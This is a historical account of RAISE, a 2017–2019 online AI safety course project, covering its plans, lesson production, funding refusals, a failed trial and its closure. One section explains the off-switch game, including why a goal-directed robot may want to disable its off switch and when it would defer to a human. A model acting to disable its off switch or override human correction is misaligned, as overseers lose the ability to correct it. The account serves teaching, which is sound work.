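# Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE), an online AI safety course project, 2017–2019

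## Origins and aims, 2017–2018

Road to AI Safety Excellence (RAISE) was a project to build an online course that would bring newcomers to research level in AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Toon Alfrink, then a bachelor's student in the Netherlands, announced it in June 2017 under the name Accelerating AI Safety Adoption in Academia (AASAA). He and a changing group of helpers launched their first set of lessons in early 2019 and stopped that June, after two funders had turned the project down. Most of the record is forum posts by the people involved, most importantly Alfrink's *RAISE post-mortem* (2019).

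Alfrink wanted to enlarge a tiny field. In *Announcing AASAA* (2017), he put it at about 50 researchers and called it "mostly talent-constrained", meaning that it lacked capable people more than money. By early 2018, the project's wiki page on LessWrong, *Road To AI Safety Excellence*, gave a figure of about 100. Neither cites a source for its number, and the doubling probably reflects loose counting more than growth.

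The claim about money had some basis. For 2017 alone, *Timeline of AI safety* lists grants from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy of $30 million to the AI company OpenAI and $3.75 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical work on AI safety. People who had grown rich on cryptocurrency also gave to MIRI, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which would later judge RAISE, opened the same year. But these large sums went to established organisations, so they are weak evidence of how easily an unknown student could raise money.

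Alfrink came to AI safety through two overlapping communities. One was centred on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI risk whose regulars often call themselves rationalists. The other was effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. He knew maybe 20 rationalists in the Netherlands and had 10 to 15 hours a week to spare. When a reader of the post-mortem asked why the project had seemed a good idea, Alfrink recalled visiting Berkeley, California, where people were discussing a new prediction that the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, was only 15 years away. He felt he had to do something. Looking back, he thought he had been "a little bit too impressed by the fad of the day", and added that he was not very good at knowing his true motives.

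### The AASAA plan

In the announcement, Alfrink described people he had met who were intelligent, worried about AI and willing to change careers, but stuck. He gave three reasons. They had to learn each idea from the paper in which it first appeared, and nobody had distilled those papers into clear explanations. Unless they were lucky, they had no one to guide them or answer questions. And if they finished, they had no assurance that their work would be good enough to earn a salary or be useful. Alfrink argued that only people with a taste for risk or a very good safety net would take this on. He thought the field's existing members were such people, and that they were wrong to expect everyone else to manage as they had.

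He proposed three remedies:

- a tested path with signposts, so that learners could see how far they had come
- social reinforcement, so that the urge to conform would help them along
- good explanations, to make the learning quick and cheap

These address two of the three obstacles. Explanations deal with the papers, and a path followed with other people deals with the isolation, but nothing here improves anyone's chance of getting a job.

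AASAA had two phases. In phase A, volunteers would distil the field into a MOOC (a massive open online course) called "Introduction to AI safety". In phase B, they would show the MOOC to universities as proof that the subject could be taught, and persuade them to teach it. Alfrink reasoned that most researchers meet their topic as students, choose it because it interests them and stay with it for their whole career. He considered AI safety interesting, so he concluded that its unpopularity had to come from lack of exposure. He assumed that a sizable number of students would end up working in the field if they met it early, but said somebody ought to check this.

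Readers on LessWrong mostly welcomed the plan, but several pointed out weaknesses. One asked for evidence that the field lacked people. Alfrink replied with a passage from November 2015, according to which the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had won large grants but might not find enough good researchers to fill their posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research, and Open Philanthropy had added only $1 million because it believed this extra amount covered the remaining good proposals. Higher salaries would not help much, according to the same passage, because the skills took years to acquire. Alfrink conceded that the passage was old and asked to be corrected if things had changed. The sceptic had the impression, from a single conversation, that people competed hard for PhD places in the field and that only top-level talent was scarce.

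The evidence on both sides is thin, but the distinction matters for a course. If the shortage was at the top, an introduction for beginners would mainly add applicants for the same few places. The 2015 passage also mentioned funders whom more students would not have satisfied, because they doubted that anyone could make progress on the problem and wanted to see a demonstration first.

Another reader thought it a mistake to court people in mid-career, and told Alfrink to go after talented people still at university or a few years out. Alfrink agreed. He also admitted that the part of the plan about convincing academics was "still a bit vague", that he did not know how new fields become fashionable in academia, and that for now the project was working on the MOOC, which he thought valuable in itself. So phase B was already on hold within the comment thread of its own announcement. (Harvard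 did offer a course of the kind he had in mind, CS 2881, in autumn 2025, as its teacher announced in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025).)

One reader commented that the best explanations he knew came from researchers who explained things part-time, and that universities succeed largely because they get researchers to teach. He suggested that perhaps MIRI should make its staff spend half their time explaining. Someone replied that the same arrangement gives universities teachers who hate teaching, and that clear material saves a student's time whoever wrote it. When RAISE appealed for funds in 2018, Alfrink argued that explaining is a separate creative skill, and that a small team that practised it with enough focus might become better at it than people who never had. That is a reasonable bet for a settled subject, but it looks riskier for AI safety. Alfrink told a reader who asked about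 difficulty that some of the material needed only algebra, some needed logic, machine learning or category theory, and some had no formal statement yet.

### From universities to a campus

By early 2018 the project had its new name and no longer included academia, though persuading academics to model a course on this one "could be" the next step. The course had originally been for any student, but according to the page on LessWrong, it would now first serve those who were "philosophically aligned". In practice, besides knowing mathematics and logic, students would need to have read the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the long essay series on LessWrong known as the sequences, or the popular blog *Wait But Why*.

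This change was significant because the case for phase B had rested on students who had never heard of AI safety but would like it once they did. A course for people who were already convinced could not reach those students, which limited how far RAISE could enlarge the field.

One reader of the 2018 appeal pressed on this. Why help effective altruists change careers, instead of making it easier for PhD students in computer science to work on safety? Why build something new when universities already existed? Alfrink replied that both approaches were valid, and then gave his case against universities, as a first stab and not as RAISE's official view:

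- Every bachelor's degree takes three years, however much or little there is to learn, and students get little personal attention and a good deal of petty punishment.
- Dutch students put in perhaps 15 hours a week, by his guess, where the stakes called for 60 or more.
- Academics who would like to write better explanations cannot spare the time from publishing, so they fall back on standard textbooks and old slides.
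- It takes at least five years from leaving school to doing useful work, and he thought two should be enough.

Alfrink argued that the real problem was that universities were old bureaucracies full of entrenched interests, and that fixing them would take more effort than starting afresh. Anyone might have the other faults, he said. Most of the figures are guesses from one student's experience in one country, and the comparison is lopsided because it sets universities as Alfrink had known them against an institution that did not exist yet. Others shared his instinct. Transformer's later article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about AI's existential risks built their own intellectual ecosystem, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths.

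The appeal traces RAISE to a brainstorm at LessWrong Netherlands nine months earlier, where those present felt that academia "wasn't fit" to give the field the attention it deserved and decided to act themselves. Yet in June 2017 Alfrink had called academia a giant research machine that the field was failing to use, and had made winning it over half of his plan. The group may have disagreed among themselves, but more likely their 2018 view of academia had changed how they remembered 2017.

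Without the universities, RAISE would have to provide on its own whatever they might have provided. The wiki page outlines how someone might become an AI safety researcher in 2020, if all went well. A reader finishes Tim Urban's *Road to Superintelligence*, a *Wait But Why* article that hundreds of thousands of people had read, and finds a link at the bottom for those who want to work on the problem. The link leads to a series of articles on Arbital, a website for explanations. The articles teach the mathematics that safety papers assume, including probability, game theory and the theory of what computers can and cannot compute. Anyone studying a technical subject should mostly be able to follow them, as should some gifted school-leavers. At the end, the reader gets congratulations and a link to the course.

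The course would then cover technical subjects such as corrigibility (whether an AI system lets its operators correct it or switch it off) and value learning, and broader ones such as how to prevent an arms race over AI. Software would mark the assignments. An occasional assignment would pose an open problem, and a single competent recruiter would read the more interesting attempts and pick out the students with the most potential. Everyone who finished would receive a polished certificate, "something to print and hang on the wall". RAISE would also keep an index of local study groups, which outsiders had no way to find, so that students could study with others.

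The recruiter and the certificate are the first parts of these plans to address the missing job. Alfrink later said that would-be researchers were held back by a lack of good education and of "hero licensing", by which he meant something like permission to attempt important work. However, the certificate would be valuable only if employers trusted it, and the sketch does not explain why a safety organisation would.

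Alfrink expanded the project's aims again in the funding appeal. "The ultimate vision of RAISE isn't a course, it's a campus", he wrote, and the goal was now to train new researchers by whatever means necessary. He had in mind an online hub for study groups, a licensing centre or talent agency specialising in measuring research ability, and free lodging for the best students at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, which gave people working on EA projects room and board. These plans would have to wait because the course was taking up all the team's capacity. He did not expect the course itself to be hard, writing that university teachers often put one together alone in a matter of weeks and get away with it.

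### The Dutch setting and AI Safety Camp

RAISE drew on a small circle in which people held several roles at once. Alfrink had co-founded LessWrong Netherlands in 2016, according to the biography in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2* (2019), a post he drafted himself. At the end of January 2018, the wiki page listed Alfrink, Veerle de Goederen, Remmelt Ellen, Johannes Heidecke and Mati Roy as having full responsibility for the project, which meant spending at least a day a week on it and losing sleep when things went wrong. About a dozen others came to a weekly study group.

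Ellen oversaw planning for the RAISE team. He was also operations manager of Effective Altruism Netherlands, which he had co-founded as a registered charity in 2017, and he helped to launch AI Safety Camp in 2018. He listed the charity and the camp, but not RAISE, among his past work in *Consider paying me (or another entrepreneur) to create services for effective altruism* (2020).

AI Safety Camp began separately from RAISE, though the two projects shared people and a purpose and had nearly the same internet address. According to Linda Linsefors and a co-author, Linsefors, who had a doctorate in physics, went to an EA conference in London in November 2017 looking for others to do safety research with, and left with a vague plan for a retreat. Ellen met her afterwards, and within a week they had a team of organisers. One of them was Nandi Schoots, who also attended RAISE's study group and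 worked on its material about reinforcement learning. *AISC 1*, a summary of the first camp, names six organisers, and Alfrink is not among them.

*AI Safety Research Camp*, the organisers' proposal of February 2018, called the camp a "natural complement" to projects such as RAISE, because a course would teach the foundations and a camp might be the student's next step. The camp had no teachers, and participants had to arrive knowing enough to do research together. Its money went through the bank account of Effective Altruism Netherlands, which links the camp to that charity and not to RAISE.

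RAISE asked experts willing to advise on the course to write to a mailbox at aisafety.camp. According to LessWrong's edit history, Alfrink later retired the wiki page with a pointer to the same domain. The camp's website and mailbox in 2018 were at aisafetycamp.com. The addresses may well be similar because the two projects had people in common, but neither the camp's proposal nor RAISE's appeal for experts describes either project as a branch of the other. The course was supposed to feed into the camp, but some twenty people had already spent ten days on research at the camp in Gran Canaria in April 2018, ten months before RAISE launched its first lessons.

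## How the course was made and what it taught, 2017–2019

Alfrink had expected a course to be easy to make, but according to LessWrong's page on the project, the first volunteers struggled to understand a topic well on their own. So they started a weekly study group and planned to use its notes as course material. They began with corrigibility and planned to use whatever method worked there for the rest of the field.

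### From papers to lessons

The method had five steps:

1. Members of the group read the papers on a topic and summarised them.
2. They drew mind maps of how the ideas fitted together.
3. They decided which videos the topic needed, and drafted a script for each from the summaries and mind maps.
4. Robert Miles, who was already known for his YouTube videos on AI safety, revised the scripts and filmed them.
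5. The group wrote exercises for each video and tried out one another's, and a selection went into the course.

Each lecture segment would last three to six minutes, with questions in between to keep students engaged. Miles filmed at a light board, which lets a lecturer write while facing the camera. Alfrink had gone to London to help him build it.

An early version followed the structure of the papers. The team later preferred to break the ideas down and explain each one afresh, because they thought a good explanation adds shortcuts that the original lacks. This required people who understood the ideas well, and RAISE had few. Members of the study group needed no technical background. A content developer with near-complete knowledge of the subject was supposed to check their work and go through the scripts with Miles every week, but the post was vacant at the end of January 2018. Alfrink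 told one reader that he had not read everything the group had written on corrigibility and did not vouch for every piece.

By the time of the 2018 appeal, the group had produced 9 summaries, 4 mind maps, 12 lecture scripts, 4 recorded presentations of papers and one pilot lesson. The pilot had taken about three months, with each volunteer working about four hours a week. Alfrink thought this made the team look slower than it was, because about 60% of the work on another six or seven lessons was also done. Even so, he expected corrigibility to take about six more months and the whole of AI safety five years or more. He wanted to finish a unit every three months and the whole course within two years.

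The main obstacle was turnover. Alfrink wrote in the *RAISE post-mortem* that more than 80 people signed up to help, but most did not turn up consistently. If all of them had put in four hours a week, RAISE would have had the equivalent of eight full-time workers. The dozen or so people in the study group amounted to little more than one full-time worker. Volunteers had no contracts, so the organisers never knew how many would come and could not plan far ahead. They spent much of their time introducing newcomers to the work, and it took a while to find out whether each person's summaries were good.

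RAISE wanted to hire a content developer to lead a smaller group of volunteers who had shown dedication. Over time, it moved from volunteers to paid staff.

### The pilot lesson and the off-switch game

The pilot lesson appeared as "Corrigibility 1". When RAISE asked for expert advice, it said it had distilled about nine papers for the unit. One reader came to think more highly of the project after trying the lesson, and called it a decent introduction to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016).

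A robot with a goal will usually fail to achieve it if someone switches the robot off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. In the paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when a robot would prefer to leave the switch alone. In their game, the robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It has an action in mind and can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Being off is worth 0.

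In an example with invented numbers, the robot believes its action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a well-informed human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human knows whether the action is good or bad and stops it only when it is bad. The robot gains 4 on average over acting at once, because it has a 0.4 chance of avoiding a loss of 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This holds even if the robot is fairly confident, because the human's decision still gives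 it useful information.

Suppose that the human in the same example makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*. At *e* = 0.2 that is 4, so the robot should still wait. At *e* = 0.5 the human's choice is no better than chance, waiting is worth only 1, and the robot should act. The two options are equal at *e* = 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot does harm by acting on its own. With these symmetrical stakes, the robot should therefore defer as long as the human errs less often than the robot would. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, it would ignore a human who was wrong more than 5% of the time.

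The paper has a subtler model of error, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The human lets an action of value *U* go ahead with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where β measures how unreliable the human is. With β = 10, the human in the example errs about 27% of the time and waiting is worth about 3.3. With β = 30, waiting is worth about 1.8 and the robot acts. A robot that is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

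A robot with too little confidence in its own estimates is not much use, so designers should not simply make robots as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot's usefulness fell more when it had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only by watching whether the human presses the switch. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, learn what the human wants and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later extended the result to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might hold, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

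This subject suited a first lesson because students can work through the central argument with school arithmetic and learn about a real disagreement over whether uncertainty is enough to keep a machine under control.

### The prerequisites track

Much of the field's mathematics is harder than this. RAISE had long wanted to offer a track that someone could follow straight from school, and in spring 2018 the team discovered that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had begun one in 2015 and abandoned it. The team and the pair began working together. A team member later explained that RAISE was now doing two things at once because the track had been "too good to pass up".

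In *Soon*, Alfrink, de Goederen and colleagues (2018) promised a module every Friday from 4 May 2018. They had at least 20 weeks of content to start with, and reported that leading figures in AI safety, whom they did not name, had all liked it. They aimed to "80/20" a bachelor's degree, so that students would learn 80% of the relevant concepts from 20% of the material. Unlike the corrigibility scripts, the modules relied on existing textbooks, with a few added exercises to check what students had learned. The team soon slowed to one module every two weeks because a study group working a week ahead was adding material that they did not want to rush.

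In the full curriculum, which RAISE posted in July 2019 after the project had closed, the main path has 20 levels. It draws on three subjects:

- **Logic and proof.** Students begin by translating ordinary arguments into symbols and testing whether they are valid, and go on to write formal proofs.
- **Set theory.** They learn how to build functions and numbers out of sets, and how to show that some infinite sets are too large to list.
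- **Computability.** They study Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer, and the halting problem, the fact that no program can tell for every other program whether it will ever stop.

The path ends with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which set limits on what formal systems can prove. The curriculum justifies the path on the grounds that an AI reasoning within a formal system would run into the same limits, which its designers would have to get around or show to be irrelevant. That was a natural concern for anyone following MIRI's work, but it has little relevance to systems that learn from data.

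Thirteen of the 20 levels were available online. The online lessons stopped at isomorphisms, which are exact matches between mathematical structures, so they did not reach Gödel's work. The lessons were free, but students had to buy textbooks for set theory and computability.

The first version was also difficult. Level 1 involved 45 pages of reading and could take someone new to logic ten hours, and many of the textbooks had no solutions to their problems. According to RAISE's *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* update of early 2019, the team stopped adding lessons in August 2018 and began to rework the seven levels it had published. It split up level 1, put problems and solutions into the lessons and made the extra exercises optional. These changes were sensible, but they took months, during which the track hardly grew.

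Readers had noticed a larger gap as soon as RAISE announced the track, which had nothing on machine learning, the approach taken at OpenAI and DeepMind. One asked whether the track was only for MIRI's kind of research. Istre replied that his training was entirely in the foundations of mathematics, which made MIRI's approach the natural place to start. He was working on the gaps in his knowledge and planned to extend the track. Other readers defended the narrow focus, saying that good machine learning courses already existed and that a small team was better off doing one thing well. One thought that the hard part of either approach was working out which questions to ask, and that nobody had good material on that. Istre agreed that he should not try to replace what experts had written. He said that people who wanted to learn MIRI's kind of mathematics currently got a map of a whole mountain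 range and a "good luck", and that he wanted to show them the easiest trail.

The extension never came, and RAISE acknowledged in July 2019 that the track was not useful for machine learning. Its list of prerequisites had included probability and linear algebra, which machine learning depends on, but the finished curriculum teaches neither as a subject.

When levels 10 to 12 came out in March 2019, another reader commented under RAISE's announcement that the curriculum looked "sparse". The reader wrote that computer science students cover these topics in their first two years, while someone who had taught himself enough to contribute to MIRI-style work had studied far more, at something closer to graduate level. The reader also asked who the course was for and how good its students would be at the end. A full-time content developer at RAISE answered that the overview page showed only examples.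 The developer said the team wanted to map all of AI safety and then explain each concept along with whatever it depended on, which could suit several audiences. Students should end up knowing almost as much as if they had read the papers, the developer added, and early figures suggested that they would get there faster. The reply described the team's ambition reasonably well but did not settle the reader's question of whether the course offered enough mathematics.

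A reader of the July 2019 curriculum had the opposite complaint, that it assumed people need too much mathematics. The reader argued that big insights often come before anyone has the language to state them precisely, and that the list might scare off people who could have had one. The two complaints can both be right, because a course can have too little mathematics for one kind of research and too much for another, and RAISE had never worked out which kind its students would do.

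### The EA Hotel and the 2019 lessons

About a year into the project, Alfrink moved it to the EA Hotel and set up a content team there. Until then, RAISE had been able to pay about one full-time worker, at a low wage. At the hotel it grew to about four, and by his account production "shot up". This was possible because the hotel was cheap. According to its fundraising post, room, board and a stipend cost about £6,000 per resident a year. Alfrink was also one of the hotel's two managers when the post appeared. He later wrote that he had spent nearly all his time at RAISE on overhead and had not been able to review much of what the others made.

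The lessons ran on Grasple, an online teaching platform that RAISE could use for free. Grasple was probably the statistics platform that the team had picked in early 2018, whose owners planned to give it a more neutral name. Students had to register, which put some off. One landed on a different course by mistake and complained about a €34 charge, and another thought only students from certain universities could sign up.

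RAISE announced its minimum viable product, a first version good enough to release, on 26 February 2019. It had two tracks, and the team advised students to set aside a full day a week for each. The team also looked for testers to interview about where they got confused. Neither track covered corrigibility, which the volunteers had spent their first year on, but the team still counted it as part of the main course.

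The first track covered inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns it. In IRL, the machine observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. This matters for AI safety because people are bad at writing down exactly what they want, but their behaviour reveals some of it.

The first lesson covered a basic difficulty called degeneracy. Suppose a machine watches someone walk to a café every morning and assumes that she is acting optimally for her own goals. She may want coffee, company or exercise. But her reward may also be zero for everything, in which case walking to the café is as good as anything else. A reward of zero, or any other constant, fits any behaviour, so the machine needs more evidence or further assumptions to learn anything useful.

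The later lessons took up ways of supplying these, and then moved on to other ways of learning from people. RAISE published all eight between 4 March and 22 April 2019:

1. *Inverse reinforcement learning and the problem of degeneracy.*
2. *Multiple experimentation*: watching the same person in several different settings, which rules out more of the possible rewards.
3. *Feature matching*: describing situations by a few measurable features, and looking for behaviour that produces the same average amounts of each as the person's does.
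4. *Maximum entropy and Bayesian IRL*: choosing the least committal explanation that fits the evidence, or keeping a probability for each possible reward.
5. *Maximum causal entropy IRL*: extending the maximum entropy method to cases where chance events unfold as the person acts.
6. *Active reward learning*: asking the person questions chosen to be informative.
7. *Cooperative IRL*: treating the human and the robot as partners who both pursue the human's reward, which only the human knows.
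8. *Generative adversarial imitation learning*: training a machine to imitate people so well that a second program cannot tell the difference, without working out their reward first.

The seventh lesson came close to the subject of the pilot, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had built the off-switch game as a case of cooperative IRL. The rest of the prerequisites track would have done little to prepare students for the pilot. For example, knowing Gödel's theorems is little help with feature matching. RAISE filled some of these gaps as it went along, adding short lessons on featurization and support vector machines (a method of sorting data into classes) to *IRL 3/8* (2019), and one on Gaussian processes (which make predictions and estimate how uncertain they are) to *IRL 6/8* (2019).

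The second track covered iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), and RAISE largely adapted it from a series of posts by Paul Christiano, who had proposed the method. *Machine Learning Projects on IDA* explains that the method is meant for tasks that people cannot demonstrate or even judge well, but where they can solve easy cases and have a rough idea of how to approach hard ones. In OpenAI's description, an AI would first learn small tasks that people can do. In the amplification step, people would tackle slightly harder tasks by breaking them into small ones and giving those to the AI. In the distillation step, the AI would train on the resulting solutions and learn to do the harder tasks directly. The cycle would then repeat at the next level of difficulty. RAISE also used "distillation" in an unrelated sense, to mean rewriting papers.

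The track had 14 parts, which RAISE released in batches on four Thursdays in March. Parts 1 to 4 stated the problem, and parts 5 to 8 dealt with agents that choose whatever action they expect a human overseer to approve of. Part 9 set out the scheme, and parts 11 to 14 covered future directions. RAISE's list of posts has no separate entry for part 10.

According to *IRL 5/8*, the team held back the fifth IRL lesson for three days so that it would not interfere with a trial of the course. The number of people who took any of the lessons is unknown. Grasple collected so little data on how students used them that the team admitted in *Our plan for 2019-2020* that it was "greatly unaware" of how much the course was being used.

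## Funding, the failed trial and the closure in 2019

RAISE was releasing these lessons with almost no money. In the 2018 appeal, Alfrink had asked for $30,000 to cover the coming year, and another $30,000 if donors were willing to give more. A content developer's wage was to be one of the main expenses. He was unsure how much to expect, but thought returns would not start to diminish until well beyond $200,000. A moderator moved the appeal off LessWrong's front page under a rule against announcements by organisations. At least one reader donated and shared the appeal on Facebook.

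RAISE does not seem to have published any accounts, and neither the names of its cash donors nor the sizes of their donations are public. Alfrink wrote in the *RAISE post-mortem* that "a couple of prominent" AI safety organisations, which he did not name, sometimes gave money because they thought the project might prove very valuable. He also thanked 20 people for their time, effort or funding, without saying who gave which. Since the income covered only about one low wage, RAISE probably fell far short of its second target.

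RAISE never had enough money to last more than two months. If it was spending at the rate of its first target, it never held more than about $5,000. Alfrink wrote that fundraising took up so much attention that it became a lot harder to make anything. In June 2019 the team said that the pressure to show quick results may have been healthy, although it had also forced sacrifices they did not want to make.

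The move to the EA Hotel eased this because the hotel gave support in kind. It was the only sponsor RAISE named when it launched its lessons, and the team asked readers who liked the work to donate to the hotel. When the hotel was three-quarters full, an extra guest cost it about £4,000 a year, compared with an average of £6,000 per guest. For a team of about four, that is £16,000 to £24,000 a year, and the upper figure is close to what RAISE had first asked for in cash. But the hotel was also short of money, and in spring 2019 its founder wrote that its funding was too insecure for him to start hiring a full-time manager.

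### The Long-Term Future Fund

RAISE and the hotel both sought money from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), whose managers were volunteers with other jobs. Early in 2019 the fund took applications for a month, then reopened for two more weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. Its payout report, *April 2019* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150, and includes neither RAISE nor the hotel. RAISE is also missing from the longer list that the fund had first posted on the EA Forum (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019), which had 23 recommendations worth $923,150. Private donors funded the two recommendations that are not in the payout report.

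Alfrink says the fund declined a request from RAISE after the launch on 26 February, but he does not give the date. The team was writing about the refusal by 3 June. These dates fit the spring round, though the payout report mentions RAISE only in explaining a grant to Robert Miles, the project's lecturer.

Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, more than RAISE had first sought for a full year. In the previous round, he had asked for money to make videos with RAISE. Oliver Habryka, the fund member who wrote up the grant, did not think working with RAISE was the best use of Miles's talent, and was "skeptical of the product RAISE is currently trying to develop". He preferred that Miles make his own videos and help other organisations, but left him free to keep working with RAISE if he thought that more valuable.

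Other grants in the same round help to show that the fund's doubts concerned the course itself. Johannes Heidecke, one of the five people in charge of RAISE in early 2018, got $25,000 for AI Safety Camp. Another grantee got $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD. So the fund was willing to pay for clear explanations and to help newcomers into the field, and had no objection to people who had worked on RAISE.

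Habryka's praise for Alex Turner, a PhD student who received $30,000, suggests one reason. Turner had read and reviewed many mathematics textbooks, but he began working on open problems long before he had covered the usually recommended background. Habryka wanted many others to follow this example. RAISE's prerequisites track encouraged nearly the opposite, with 20 levels of mathematics before any AI safety.

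The team found the refusal "especially meaningful" because the fund did not seem to be short of money. This reasoning is broadly sound. A funder who can afford only a few grants will turn down good projects to pay for better ones, so its refusal is only weak evidence that a project is bad. A refusal from a funder with money to spare means that the funder does not think the project is worth its cost.

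The fund had less freedom to spend than the team supposed. Habryka described adding up proposed grants until the budget ran out. He was also short of time, and said he had rejected some plans that seemed good because checking the applicants would have taken a lot of work. The fund had almost 100 applications, and he estimated that investigating a stranger properly would take at least five hours and often ten. Many applicants in that round must therefore have been refused mainly because nobody on the committee knew them.

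This excuse is weak in RAISE's case. Habryka knew the project well enough to have written down an opinion of its product. The procedure also gave unusual projects a fair chance, because late in the round each manager got a share of the budget to hand out mostly at their own discretion unless a colleague objected. One manager's enthusiasm could therefore be enough. If RAISE did apply in that round, either no manager was keen enough to fund it or a colleague vetoed the grant.

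### The April trial

RAISE tested its course in April 2019, after a funder gave it one month to do so. The team reported in June that it "didn't get a positive result", and blamed the design of the test. There were few participants, their results varied widely, and nobody had tested what they knew before the course. The team thought such a pre-test would have been nearly impossible within the month. It did not publish the number of participants or their scores, or say whether it had a comparison group.

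Such a trial can reveal little, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 10 people take the course, 10 do not, and all 20 then sit a test marked out of 100. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, which means that someone's score is typically about 20 points from the average. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of √(20²/10 + 20²/10), or about 9 points, which is roughly how far luck alone would push the groups apart if the course did nothing. Researchers usually want a difference of about two standard errors, here 18 points, before they rule out luck.

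Testing people before the course would help because much of the variation in scores comes from what they already know. If scores before and after the course correlate at 0.8, comparing each person's improvement cuts the standard error to just under 6 points and the threshold to about 11.

| True gain from the course | Chance of detecting it, test afterwards only | Chance of detecting it, tests before and after |
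|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 13% |
| 10 points | 19% | 41% |
| 18 points | 50% | 88% |
| 25 points | 79% | 99% |

A 10-point rise in scores would be a good result for a course, but this trial had only a 20% chance of detecting one. To have an 80% chance without testing participants beforehand, RAISE would have needed more than 60 people in each group.

The April result is therefore very weak evidence that the course failed to teach. It better shows the pressure RAISE was under, since a team with only enough money for two months could not easily refuse a funder's deadline, even for a test that was unlikely to be conclusive. A good result might not have saved the project either, because Habryka doubted whether the team knew what people ought to learn, and a test of how well students had learned RAISE's material would not have addressed that doubt.

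The funder who set the deadline may have been the major AI safety research organisation that stopped supporting RAISE that spring. Alfrink calls its money "experimental funding", which would fit a quick trial, but nobody has publicly linked the two. The organisation asked him not to name it. He does not mention the trial in the post-mortem, which suggests he gave it less weight than the two refusals.

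### From course to consultancy

The organisation's withdrawal and the LTFF's refusal changed Alfrink's view of the project. Before the launch, he had thought that the best way to get funding was to make a good course and rely on its quality. He could attribute early rejections to there being little to see. Now there was a product, and people at the centre of the field did not think it was worth funding.

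Alfrink asked for a conversation about what version of RAISE the fund would support. Accounts of the answer differ. The team wrote in June that the fund's grantmaker considered it important but hard to get more people into AI safety research. The grantmaker thought that an online course, as the first idea that sounded good, would be "a lucky shot if it worked", and that someone should think about the bigger picture first. In November Alfrink said that the people he consulted strongly agreed with the vision, but that the core product "sadly wasn't coming together" in a way that made it worth continuing. He had also received a tentative offer of a personal grant, on condition that he take a step back and think hard about what AI safety needed, but he declined it for the sake of his career.

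In response, RAISE announced on 3 June 2019 that it would stop concentrating on the course and spend the coming year on research and consulting about AI safety education. The team said its mistake from the start had been to assume it needed concrete results to be taken seriously. Without money worries, it would have begun with a long study of the field, including about six months building expertise and contacts in education. It would have asked organisations what they looked for in employees and searched for patterns among existing researchers.

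The team also argued that effective altruism was "missing a management layer". It had counted 30 organisations, large and small, involved in AI safety, and said that some did not talk to each other or even know of each other. It took the popularity of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, as a sign that people wanted someone to divide the work into roles and tell them what to do. RAISE proposed to advise grantmakers on how to invest in training researchers, show students how to test themselves quickly, suggest projects to entrepreneurs and help research organisations recruit. It hoped to take on one or two more people, who would live at the hotel for free but could not count on a salary.

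Some of this is needed, and the plan at least began with a question that RAISE had skipped in 2017. But the team had little to offer. It proposed giving strategic advice to funders who had just declined to fund it, and to organisations that knew far more than it did about the researchers they wanted.

Habryka replied that he was very likely the grantmaker in question and that the post did not summarise his views well. He said he had advised Alfrink to build his own understanding of what has to happen for AI to go well, and that telling other people what has to happen was "almost the exact opposite". He thought the new direction was possibly worse than the course, because one of his biggest worries about RAISE had been that it told people what to learn before it understood the problems itself, and it now wanted to do only that.

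He also warned against taking up coordination in response to a lack of progress on the underlying problem. He quoted another forum user, who argued that coordinating people takes as much specialist knowledge as technical work, and that each failed attempt to rally people makes it harder for the next person who tries.

Someone then challenged Habryka's advice, objecting that nobody knew what had to happen for AI to go well, not even people who had thought about it for years, and asking what he expected of RAISE. Habryka answered that he mostly wanted the team to think about the question more than they had and to learn the best models from others. He was criticising their intention more than their lack of knowledge, and contrasted curiosity about a problem with "trying to look like you are working on the problem".

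The challenger pointed out that a team with the wrong motive could just as easily pretend to be building models of AI risk. This would be harder to detect, because there is no quick way to test whether such a model is any good, and it might add to the confusion in the field. The challenger suggested giving RAISE some concrete short-term projects instead. This was a strong reply, because a course at least has students who can say where they got lost, and RAISE had only just begun to look for students. But it did not justify the consultancy, which would have had as little feedback as building models and more influence over other people.

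Another reader thought much of the proposal was ill-considered and that the team should have asked for comments before posting it. The reader copied the whole text into a shared document and annotated it. RAISE added a note at the top of its post saying it had received sizable criticism and was working on a revision.

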